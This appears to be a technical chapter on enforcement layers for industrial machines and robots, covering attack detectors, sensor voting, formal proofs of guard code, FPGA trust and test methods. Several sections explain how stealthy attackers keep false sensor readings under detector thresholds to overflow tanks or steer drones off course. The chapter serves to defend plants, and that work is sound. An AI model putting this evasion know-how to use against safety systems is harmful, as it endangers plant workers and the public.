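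Perception mistakes are hard to cover with a safety margin. A model that misses one person in 1,000 test pictures has a known error rate, but when it misses somebody, the error in distance has no limit. An enforcement layer can avoid some of these mistakes by measuring distance directly. A laser scanner can detect that something is half a metre away without recognising it as a person, although it may miss a glass door.

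### Checking readings against physics

Physics-based detection compares each reading with a prediction. If a pump adds a known amount of water to a tank, the level should rise by a predictable amount. A smaller measured rise suggests a leak, a faulty pump or a false reading.

The difference between the reading and the prediction is called the residual, *r*. Small residuals are normal because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect. A simple detector raises an alarm whenever one residual is too large. A cumulative-sum test also catches small residuals that persist, by updating a running total *S* after each reading:

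*S*_new = max(0, *S* + |*r*| − *δ*)

The designer sets *δ* slightly above the usual size of a residual, so *S* stays near zero in normal operation. The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a threshold *τ*, and *S* then resets to zero.

Suppose the pump raises the level by 2 centimetres a second, *δ* is 0.3 centimetres and *τ* is 1.5. Each prediction is the previous reading plus 2. The level starts at 150, and the readings are false from the third second.

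| Time (s) | True level (cm) | Reading (cm) | Prediction (cm) | Size of residual | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 152.1 | 152.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 154 | 153.9 | 154.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 156 | 155.2 | 155.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 158 | 156.6 | 157.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 160 | 157.8 | 158.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 162 | 159.1 | 159.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The alarm sounds at 6 seconds, when the reading is 2.9 centimetres low, just within the 3 centimetres that the switch's setting allows for. A detector that checked each residual separately and alarmed at 1 centimetre would have missed the attack.

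### Staying under the threshold

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) assumes an attacker who knows the detector's model, test and threshold *τ*, and who avoids the alarm by always keeping *S* at or below *τ*. The detection rate for such attacks is therefore zero by definition. If the designer lowers the threshold, the attacker makes the false readings less extreme and still avoids the alarm.

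In the example, the attacker can shift the first reading by *τ* + *δ*, or 1.8 centimetres, and each later reading by another 0.3. Ignoring noise, the reading can be 1.5 + 0.3*n* centimetres wrong after *n* seconds, so the detector slows the error's growth but does not limit its size. After 39 seconds the reading can be more than 13 centimetres low, enough to keep the switch set at 187 from tripping even with water at the rim.

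The error keeps growing because each prediction starts from the last reading, which is already false. A detector could instead predict the level from the pump's running time alone. False readings would not affect that prediction, but the model's own errors would add up. If the assumed flow is wrong by 1 per cent, the prediction is off by 1.2 centimetres after a minute of pumping and 72 centimetres after an hour.

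Since detection rates are useless against such an attacker, Urbina and colleagues measure how far an undetected attack can push the plant per unit of time, and compare this with the average time between false alarms. A better detector allows less damage for the same number of false alarms. They prefer the time between false alarms to a percentage because a low percentage can still mean frequent alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a detector that tests one reading a second would raise about 86 false alarms a day.

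*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) describes a related measure, the set of states an attack can cause without raising an alarm. This is the reachable set from the section on actuators, restricted to undetected attacks. A lower threshold shrinks the range of false readings that can go undetected, as *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) shows for a detector at a road junction.

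#### Tests on a water plant

Urbina and colleagues first tried ordinary attacks on a room-sized water-treatment plant, and the cumulative-sum test detected all of them. Then they made the attacks adapt to the detector. One was designed to lower the water's pH below 5, acidic enough to damage the plant's filters. None of the detector's three models could prevent this indefinitely. The attacker needed more than 5 minutes to reach that pH unnoticed when the detector used the best model, and less than 3 minutes when it used either of the others.

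Another attack was meant to overflow a tank. The PLC closes the inlet when the reading reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1, so the attacker has to make the reading 0.3 metres too low. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. With the simple test, a lot of water could spill unless the threshold was set low enough to cause frequent false alarms. The cumulative-sum test prevented spills with one false alarm every 170 minutes.

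Urbina and colleagues consider that tolerable, but it is more than eight false alarms a day from one tank. A plant can't shut down for each one, and operators may start to ignore them. Urbina and colleagues call responding to alarms one of the biggest remaining challenges, and argue that an automatic response must keep the plant safe even when the alarm is false.

#### What a detector can't see

An attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can drive the plant into any state while the readings exactly match the detector's predictions. A compromised controller that can also falsify every reading gives an attacker nearly that much control, so physics-based detection can't be the only protection against it.

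Some detectors add small, secret variations to the commands and look for their effects in the readings, a method called watermarking. A recording of old readings, like the one that Stuxnet showed the operators at Natanz, wouldn't contain the effects of the current variations. But the variations also disturb the plant, and *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) warns that the resulting loss of control performance may be unacceptable in safety-critical systems.

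### Detectors on robots and drones

Choi and colleagues apply physics-based detection to drones and ground rovers. They use test missions to fit equations, which they call control invariants, that predict how a vehicle will move given its current state and target. A control invariant describes how the vehicle normally behaves, while a safety invariant describes which states are safe.

While the vehicle is moving, the detector adds up the differences between the predicted and measured states over a short window and raises an alarm if the total is too large. It resets the total to zero after each window so that differences caused by gusts of wind don't add up over a whole flight. Choi and colleagues tested the method on 11 vehicles. It detected false sensor readings, false motor signals and corrupted settings, raised no false alarms in normal operation, and added less than 2.3 per cent to the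 computing load.

The check runs inside the vehicle's control program. Choi and colleagues designed it only for attackers outside the vehicle, and they assume these attackers can't know the controller's internal state precisely.

Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2020), in *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques*, tested attacks designed to stay under the thresholds of this detector and another common type. Neither detector caught the attacks in tests on eight vehicles, three of them real. One drone ended up more than 160 metres off course on a 5-kilometre mission, an average heading error of only about 2 degrees. Other attacks made rovers take more than 65 per cent longer to finish, or made a drone crash while landing.

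The thresholds were wide because the detectors had to tolerate wind, friction and sensor noise, and because their equations predicted the vehicles' behaviour poorly, especially during transitions such as from steady flight to landing. These wide thresholds may have prevented false alarms in the earlier tests while also letting small attacks go undetected.

A detector can be much stricter when it has accurate sensors and a good model. In *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017), an attacker trying to avoid an alarm had to keep any false shift in a robot's position below 2 centimetres and any change in its speed below 6 millimetres per second. The robot's control algorithm also kept the effects of these small attacks from building up. A designer can easily add 2 centimetres to a safety distance, but an outdoor drone would probably need a much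 larger margin.

Another approach uses a learned model to identify each sensor by its noise, which differs slightly between sensors. An abstract listed by CPS-VO, an online research library, reports tests on two water testbeds. The method identified many sensors with over 90 per cent accuracy and detected attacks designed to evade statistical detectors. It should help against forged signals, but may help less when someone manipulates what a genuine sensor measures, because the readings still contain that sensor's noise.

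### A digital twin for two water testbeds

A digital twin is a model that runs alongside a plant and uses the plant's sensor data to track its state. Homaei, Khazrak and colleagues (2026) use one in *Cyber-Resilient Digital Twins* to detect false readings and to keep the plant running afterwards. They tested it on two testbeds: SWaT, which treats water, and WADI, which distributes it.

One way to detect false readings uses a digital twin, a neural network that predicts the next readings. Its training penalises predictions that break physical rules, for example by having water appear from nowhere. A second network examines the last 50 residuals, which are the differences between the predicted and reported readings, and classifies the situation as normal, an attack on one part of the plant or an attack on several.

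Homaei and colleagues tested their detector on data recorded from the real testbeds, including 36 attacks on SWaT and 15 on WADI. Its false-alarm rate on SWaT was 3.3 per cent, compared with 5.9 per cent for the best of four other detectors, a reduction of 44.1 per cent. On WADI the reduction was 43.2 per cent. They acknowledge that the comparison favours their method, because they trained it to distinguish types of attack but trained the others only to model the data.

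A false-alarm rate of 3.3 per cent would mark about 48 minutes of normal operation a day as an attack. Homaei and colleagues say that industrial plants need a rate below 1 per cent. A stricter setting lowers the rate to 1.1 per cent but raises the average detection time from 44 seconds to 56. The level in the opening section's tank can rise 88 centimetres in 44 seconds, so the detector suits only plants where conditions change more slowly.

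After detecting an attack, the system uses model predictive control to find commands that keep the levels predicted for the next 15 steps inside their limits by a safety margin. The margin grows when the twin's predictions become less certain. Homaei and colleagues tested this on a separate simulation of the water flows, because recorded data doesn't respond to commands and so can't show whether the method works.

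| Simulated SWaT plant under attack | Full shutdown | Predictive control without the margin | Predictive control with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of disruption, relative to shutdown | 100% | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Safety limit violations | 0% | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| Time to recover | 64 minutes | 7 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

The plant kept running under predictive control, at 56.3 per cent lower cost than a shutdown. All the violations were small and brief when uncertainty was turned into a margin, but some were critical without it. This is good evidence for using such a margin, though it comes only from simulation. Homaei and colleagues calculate that the true rate of critical violations could be as high as 6.9 per cent, even with none in 51 simulated attacks.

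The mathematical proof shows less than it seems to, because it only shows that the measured readings stay within the limits, and those readings may be false during an attack. The simulation is better evidence because it tracked the true levels. Neither covers attacks on actuators. If the digital twin's predictions differ too much from the readings, the design hands control to a hardware failsafe that can shut the plant down, so the plant still needs a separate shutdown system.

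### Adding sensors, or doing without them

A second or third sensor can limit the error in a way that a detector can't. Suppose three sensors measure the level in a tank, each accurate to within 3 centimetres, and the layer uses the middle reading. If an attacker falsifies one sensor's readings, the middle reading still matches one of the other two or lies between them, so it is never more than 3 centimetres wrong, however long the attack lasts.

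A simple trip can use a vote among its sensors. The voting rule affects how easily an attacker can hide a danger and how easily they can stop the plant.

| Arrangement | Sensors to deceive to hide a danger | Sensors to deceive to stop the plant |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 2 | 1 |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 2 | 2 |

Voting also helps against accidental faults. If each of three sensors has an independent 1 in 100 chance of missing a high level, the chance that at least two miss it is about 3 in 10,000. But the same fault or attack may affect all the sensors if they are identical, so designers combine different types, such as a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank, an ultrasonic sensor above the water and a float. Foam may cause a false ultrasonic reading, but it has little effect on the pressure.

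Three types of sensor need three sets of spare parts and three maintenance routines. Their readings also differ slightly in normal use, so somebody has to decide how large a difference should raise an alarm. Extra sensors help only if enough of them give correct readings. *Detection of Network and Sensor Cyber-Attacks in Platoons of Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) proves that its detector can catch attacks, but the proof assumes that nobody has attacked the measurement of relative speed.

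Safety-rated sensors test themselves. For example, a safety laser scanner can check whether dirt is covering its window and stop the machine if it is. These sensors usually cost much more than ordinary ones and tend to detect simple conditions, such as whether anything is inside a marked zone. As with shutdown systems, a high rating doesn't show that a sensor can resist an attacker.

Limits that need no sensor, such as a smaller valve or an overflow pipe, are unaffected by false readings, but they reduce performance, as described in the section on actuators. They can also support an attack detector. *Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons* (2025) finds that limiting the lead vehicle's input confines undetected attacks to narrow bounds.

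## Verifying and testing an enforcement layer

The fifth premise from the opening section is that the enforcement layer as built matches its design. If it doesn't, accurate readings don't help. Mistakes can enter at every step between the calculation on paper and the machine on the factory floor, so each step needs its own check.

| What to check | Example of a mistake | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
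| The model of the plant | The designer assumes the brakes slow an axis by 5 m/s², but with a full load they manage only 3 | Measure the machine |
| The rule | It limits the speed of five joints and leaves out the sixth | Search for harmful commands in simulation |
| The code | The programmer typed "less than" for "greater than" | Prove the code correct |
| The circuit | The design tool changes the order of a calculation | Compare the circuit's outputs with the code's |
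| The assembled machine | An electrician connected the trip to the wrong contactor | Trip it and see what stops |

Checking one row reveals little about the others. For example, a perfect proof of the code would not reveal that, with the weaker brakes, the moving axis from the section on safety invariants needs 35 centimetres to stop instead of 25.

### Proving a guard function

A deductive proof shows that code meets its specification for every possible input, without running the code. Lerner used Frama-C to prove parts of his guards this way. The engineer writes the specification as comments in the C code, Frama-C turns the code and comments into logical statements, and a separate program, the prover, tries to show that each statement is true.

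One of the functions checks servo commands for the cargo robot. It returns 1 to accept a command and 0 to reject it. Its specification has two parts:

- If the robot has grabbed the cargo and the command is from 500 to 750, or it has dropped the cargo and the command is from 1,200 to 2,500, the function returns 1.
- If the command is outside the range for the robot's present state, the function returns 0.

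The prover treats the command as an unknown number *c*. For the "grabbed" state, it proves that whenever 500 ≤ *c* ≤ 750, the comparisons in the code lead to the line that returns 1. This one argument covers all 251 permitted values. For the second part of the specification, the prover uses similar reasoning to show that the function returns 0 for the rest of the 4.3 billion values a 32-bit command can take. It also proves that the two parts of the specification never overlap and together cover every case.

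The proof assumes the robot's reported state is correct. If the software that tracks the state reports "dropped" while the robot is still holding its cargo, the function accepts a command that drops the cargo and still meets its specification. The claim to cover every case also holds only if the state is always "grabbed" or "dropped", but the four-bit register that stores it can hold 16 values. The code returns 0 for all the others, a sensible default that the specification doesn't mention.

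A function this small hardly needs a proof, because a computer making 100 million calls a second could try every command in both states in under a minute and a half. The monitor in TECEP, the forerunner of TAIGA, has three 32-bit inputs. Trying every combination at the same speed would take about 25 trillion years, so functions like this one need a proof.

For this monitor, Lerner proved that if the motor's measured, modelled or predicted speed is outside its limits, the function returns the backup controller's command. Each of the two parts of the specification produced 96 statements to prove. The prover Alt-Ergo proved all of them within a few minutes, but another prover, Z3, timed out on some.

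The other part of the specification, which covers normal operation, states that the function doesn't register a fault if all three speeds are within limits. Lerner concludes that the monitor correctly selects the main controller's command under normal conditions, but this goes slightly further than the proof. After a fault, the code keeps the backup in control for another 200 cycles, even if every speed is back within limits. So although the proof shows that the monitor blocks bad commands, it doesn't show that the monitor passes the main controller's command whenever the speeds are within limits.

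The proof also leaves out the tool's additional safety checks for this function, which Lerner didn't consider, and low-level timing, which proofs about C code don't cover. Timing matters because a guard can't use a correct answer that arrives too late. The specification also ignores "not a number", a special value that can result from a failed calculation. Every comparison with it is false, so it is neither inside the limits nor outside them. A tester should test the finished circuit with this value.

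### Deriving the check from a proved model

Lerner's proofs start from a rule that an engineer wrote by hand. In ModelPlex, a method from Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer at Carnegie Mellon University, engineers first prove that a mathematical model of the controller and the plant is safe, and a program then derives the runtime check from that model.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, use the example of a robot driving along a corridor. Let *d* be its distance from the nearest obstacle, *v* its speed, *V* its top speed and *ε* the longest time between two decisions by the controller. The model has three parts:

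1. If *d* ≥ *εV*, the controller may choose any speed from 0 to *V*.
2. The controller may always stop the robot.
3. Until the next decision, at most *ε* later, *d* shrinks at the rate *v*.

The safety invariant is *d* ≥ 0. If the robot stops, *d* doesn't change. If it drives, the distance at the next decision is at least *d* − *εv*, which is at least *d* − *εV* and therefore at least 0. By induction, the robot never hits the obstacle. The model doesn't specify how the controller chooses its speed, so the proof covers any controller that follows these rules, including a learned one.

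ModelPlex then turns the model into a formula about a single decision. With *v*⁺ for the speed that the controller has just chosen, the main part is

(*d* ≥ *εV* and 0 ≤ *v*⁺ ≤ *V*) or *v*⁺ = 0.

With a top speed of 0.5 metres per second and a decision every 0.1 seconds, the robot may drive only if the obstacle is at least 5 centimetres away. The formula also requires the controller to leave the distance reading unchanged, a condition an engineer writing the check by hand might easily forget. If a decision fails the check, a fallback controller that is part of the proof overrides it.

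A separate check compares successive sensor readings with the model of the plant. If the distance falls from 40 centimetres to 30 in a tenth of a second, the gap is closing at 1 metre per second, twice the robot's top speed. Either the obstacle is moving or the sensor is wrong. In both cases the proof no longer applies, and the program signals an error.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for driverless cars, explains that these checks are enough because they finish the proof while the machine is running. The proof done in advance shows that every state the model can reach is safe. When the measurements pass the check, the machine has just taken a step that the model allows, so its new state is safe too. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out in *ModelPlex* that every model differs from the real world, and that the guarantee holds only while the real system fits the model.

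*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines whose sensors may not reveal their whole state. It shows that the checks detect a departure from the model as early as possible, when an immediate fallback could still recover, at least in the model.

### Carrying the proof down to machine code

A ModelPlex formula still has to be turned into a program. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the formulas use exact real numbers, so a computer, which rounds its numbers, can't evaluate them without error. A rounding error could make a distance that is slightly too short pass as safe.

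VeriPhy handles rounding errors by storing each quantity as an interval that certainly contains the true value. Suppose the limit is 5 centimetres and the distance lies between 4.99 and 5.01. The computer can't determine whether the robot may drive, so it uses the fallback, which the model always permits. Rounding can therefore cause an unnecessary stop but not an unsafe movement.

The rest of the process is a chain of proofs. One program proves that the model is safe, and a second rechecks that proof and shows that the intervals are sound. A compiler with its own correctness proof then produces the machine code. Each proof shows that the level above allows everything the level below does.

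Bohrer and colleagues list what people still have to trust:

- the cores of two proof programs, about 12,000 well-tested lines of code
- the translation of definitions from one of these programs to the other, some of it done by hand
- a small program that reads the proofs in
- the solver that handles the arithmetic
- whatever keeps the untrusted controller out of the checker's memory

The last item matters most to an attacker. It is the second premise, that someone who has taken over the controller can't alter the enforcement layer, and VeriPhy assumes it. An intruder who can write to the checker's memory doesn't need to find a mistake in 12,000 lines of proof software. Running VeriPhy's checker on a separate processor, in TAIGA's position, would be a stronger design than either system alone.

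Bohrer and colleagues ran the resulting program on ordinary robot hardware. The tests included a faulty controller, which the first kind of check is meant to catch, and obstacles that moved towards the robot, which the model doesn't allow for.

The model also assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly, which Bohrer and colleagues justify by the robot's low speed relative to its braking power. If an engineer reused the model for the moving axis, at 1 metre per second with a decision every 0.1 seconds, the formula would let the axis keep driving when the wall is 10 centimetres away. The axis would reach the wall at full speed a tenth of a second later, even though the proof and the machine code are correct. The check on the sensor readings might not help, because the axis never exceeds its top speed. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes follow-up work that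 supports a wider range of models, but someone still has to choose one that fits the machine.

### From code to circuit

VeriPhy produces instructions for a processor, but a guard on an FPGA needs a circuit. Lerner used a commercial high-level synthesis tool to make one from his C code. The steps before and after this one were proved, but nobody proved that the circuit behaves like the code. Lerner argues, reasonably, that a mismatch is unlikely because the code is simple and the circuit works through it one step at a time.

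The code and the circuit could produce different results if a design tool changes the order of arithmetic operations. In 32-bit floating-point, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Engineers can run the code and the circuit on the same inputs and compare the results, or use an equivalence checker, which tries to prove that two stages of a design behave identically. Lerner notes that this can also reveal errors introduced by the design tools, which he considers vulnerable to both mistakes and malicious insiders.

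The FPGA loads the guard circuit from a configuration file, so anyone who can replace that file can replace the guard. In Lerner's design, a technician has to move a jumper on the circuit board to load a new file, so neither software on the controller nor anyone on the network can do it. The chip also accepts only a file encrypted with the right key. These measures protect the file after it leaves the engineer's computer, but if an intruder alters the design before encryption, the chip will accept the altered version.

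The chip could contain something its buyer didn't order. Laboratories can photograph a chip's layers, but some ways of doing this destroy the chip, so they can be used only on a sample and not on the chip in the machine. Designers also buy ready-made circuit blocks from other companies. Lerner points out that these blocks often come with no specification or trusted copy to compare them with.

Testing is a poor way to find a hidden function in a chip. If the function responds only to one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries 100 million numbers a second needs about 5,800 years to try them all. An operator worried about this could use two guards on chips from different manufacturers and let either one stop the machine. An attacker would then have to tamper with both, but the operator would have to pay for two designs and deal with false stops from both.

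### Testing with real hardware and a simulated plant

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real enforcement layer to a computer that simulates the plant. The computer generates the signals that the sensors would send, reads the layer's outputs and calculates what the plant would do next. The layer receives the same signals as it would in a real plant, but testers can overflow the simulated tank repeatedly without spilling anything.

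*Testbed for Model-based Verification of Cyber-physical Production Systems* (2017) describes a rig at Siemens that combines a physical production system with a simulated counterpart. According to *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), engineers can run a robot's controller on a model of its scheduler, communication bus and mechanics, or on the physical platform. Having both matters because each reveals different faults. For example, a loose connector that delays one message in a million would show up only on the physical platform.

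Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see how the layer responds. A tester cuts a sensor wire, freezes a reading, removes power for half a second or flips a bit in the FPGA's configuration memory. Each time, the layer should either carry on correctly or bring the plant to a safe state.

Testers can usually cover single faults but not combinations. If a layer has 200 signals and each can fail in four ways, there are 800 single faults, which take about 13 hours to test at one minute each. Testing every pair of faults on different signals would take about 220 days. Engineers therefore have to choose the pairs that matter, and should include those an attacker could cause together.

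A good test also needs a comparison without the protection. Johnson (2025), in *Verification Tool for Securing RISC-V FPGA-Based Process Control Systems*, built two versions of a tool that checks messages on their way to a battery charger's controller. The attack was a message that set the battery's maximum voltage to 9.9 volts, above the highest value the system normally allows. The first version only raised an alarm, so the controller accepted the new limit and left the charger on. The second version blocked the message. Without the first result, the test could not have shown whether the second version stopped the attack or the attack would have failed anyway.

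The battery survived even with the first version because the charging circuit physically couldn't raise it to 9.9 volts. Johnson also compared normal charging with and without the tool and found no statistically significant difference. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the tool has no effect.

### Searching for the worst case

Random tests mostly explore ordinary situations. A worst-case search looks for commands that break the rule, using a measure of how close each simulated run came to breaking it, such as the robustness value in the section on guards. The search program starts with a sequence of commands, simulates it and records the smallest margin. It then alters the sequence and keeps the change if the margin shrinks. If the margin falls below zero, the program has found an attack that the layer doesn't stop.

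A similar search found the oscillating attack on the vehicle platoon described in the section on actuators. A tester who tried only the obvious attack would have approved an unsafe limit.

A failed search doesn't by itself prove that no attack exists. The program may be stuck at a sequence where every small change makes the margin larger, even though a very different sequence would break the limit. The search also covers only what the simulator contains, so it can't find an attack that depends on a worn brake if the simulated brakes are always new.

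### What 3,000 successful runs show

Suppose a layer passes all of 3,000 random tests. If its chance of failing each test is *p*, the chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.1 per cent. A higher failure rate would make this result even less likely, so a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. In general, after *n* tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

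High reliability therefore takes a very long time to demonstrate. For functions in constant use, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 is one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. To show that a layer fails less often than that, engineers would need 30 million hours of running without a failure, or about 3,400 years on one machine, so they also have to rely on evidence about the parts and the design. If they repair the layer after a failed test, they should restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different version.

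The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the conditions of use, which may be roughly true for accidents but not for attacks. Suppose a guard fails only if a command arrives during one particular millisecond of a ten-second work cycle. A random command has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it, so 3,000 random runs would miss the flaw about 74 per cent of the time. An attacker who finds that millisecond can make the guard fail in every cycle, even if it passed all 3,000 tests.

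### A shield that scored well by stopping the robot

A layer can also pass its tests because the tests measure the wrong thing. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a shield for simulated robot arms and judged it by how many rule violations it removed. It removed 98 to 100 per cent of violations on five tasks and 34.9 per cent on a sixth, but the robots completed none of the six tasks with the shield on.

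The cause was a keep-out zone set across the middle of the workspace. One of the shield's four rules discarded the robot's whole action whenever it conflicted with this zone, which happened on 75 to 100 per cent of steps. The code applied its settings correctly. The researchers' own test did not measure whether the robot finished its work, so a shield that blocked most of the robot's actions looked nearly perfect.

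Qin and colleagues also warn against judging by a single run. One learning method's best success rate ranged from 23.3 to 73.3 per cent, depending only on its random seed. If a lucky run with a shield were compared with an unlucky run without one, the shield could appear to triple the robot's success rate.

Learned controllers need retesting after each retraining. Qin and colleagues built a gate that compares each new version with the old one before release, and tested it with 12 worse versions. The gate rejected all 12, but it also rejected 22.5 per cent of the good ones. By the calculation above, 12 successes are compatible with a gate that misses up to 22 per cent of bad versions, and they acknowledge that the way they calibrated the gate made the 12 rejections nearly certain. A second detector, designed to catch bad versions after release, caught nine of the 12.

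### Monitoring a learned safety certificate

Some shields rely on a barrier function that a neural network learned from data. The function may be wrong if the real machine differs from the training data, and testing it before use can't rule this out. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the function continuously while the machine runs.

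The learned function *B* measures danger. It is never negative, it is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set, and on average it should not rise from one step to the next. If all three conditions hold, the chance that the machine ever leaves the safe set is at most the value of *B* at the start. A robot that starts at *B* = 0.05 has at most a 5 per cent chance of leaving. *B* may fail the third condition, so the monitor tests that one.

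The monitor works like a gambler who bets that the condition is false. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it at every step by

1 + *λδ*,

where *δ* is the latest change in *B* and *λ* is the size of the bet, chosen before the change is known. If the condition is true, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An alarm at 20 therefore gives a false alarm in at most 5 per cent of runs, however long each run lasts.

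Suppose *λ* is 5 and *B* never changes by more than 0.2 in one step. A rise of 0.04 in *B* multiplies the score by 1.2, and a fall of 0.04 multiplies it by 0.8. Together they multiply it by 0.96, so random fluctuations don't build up. But if *B* rises by 0.04 at every step, the score passes 20 after 17 steps. If *B* started at 0.05, it is then at 0.73, and the robot is still in the safe set.

If *B* rises faster, by 0.2 at every step, the score doubles each time and passes 20 at the fifth step, when *B* is 1.05 and the robot may already be outside the safe set. Cao and colleagues say that an alarm is evidence against the certificate and doesn't predict that the machine is about to become unsafe. The monitor therefore can't replace a guard that acts on distance or speed.

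In a test with a learned vision-language-action controller, Cao and colleagues connected the alarm to an intervention chosen in advance, and fewer runs became unsafe. The calculation took 0.43 milliseconds per step. A robot that does 100 runs a day could have up to five false alarms a day at the 5 per cent setting, so the owner must be able to tolerate the intervention that often.

### Tests for a finished layer

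An enforcement layer should block known bad commands, let known good ones through and stop the machine within a measured time. It has to pass all three tests with the same settings, because a layer that discards every command would pass the first test and might pass the third, while one that lets every command through would pass the second.

The most useful commands to test are those on either side of each limit, where a programmer is most likely to have made a mistake. For Lerner's servo guard they are:

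| State of the robot | Should block | Should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo grabbed | 499 and 751 | 500 and 750 |
| Cargo dropped | 1,199 and 2,501 | 1,200 and 2,500 |

The tester should send these bad commands along every route to the motor, including the service port and the handheld control unit, and check the motor as well as the guard's log. The bad commands should also include everything the worst-case search found. For good commands, engineers can record a few weeks of ordinary work and replay it through the layer. Someone then has to investigate each blocked command to find out whether it is a false alarm or a danger that nobody had noticed.

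The stopping test has to include the whole chain, from the event that should trip the layer to the moment the machine stops. The tester drives the moving axis at 1 metre per second, commands the strongest acceleration as it crosses the limit and measures how far it travels before stopping. This distance must be less than the 25 centimetres in the design. The tester should measure it with a separate instrument, because a wrongly calibrated position sensor's own readings would not reveal the error. The test should be repeated with the heaviest load and with hot, worn brakes.

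The measured stopping distances are more informative than the number of passes. Twenty successful stops show only that the failure rate is probably below 14 per cent. If all 20 distances were between 20 and 21 centimetres, the axis has a comfortable margin, but if several were above 24, a little more brake wear will use it up. Engineers should repeat the test regularly and after any change to the brakes, the load, the rules or the software that generates the circuit.
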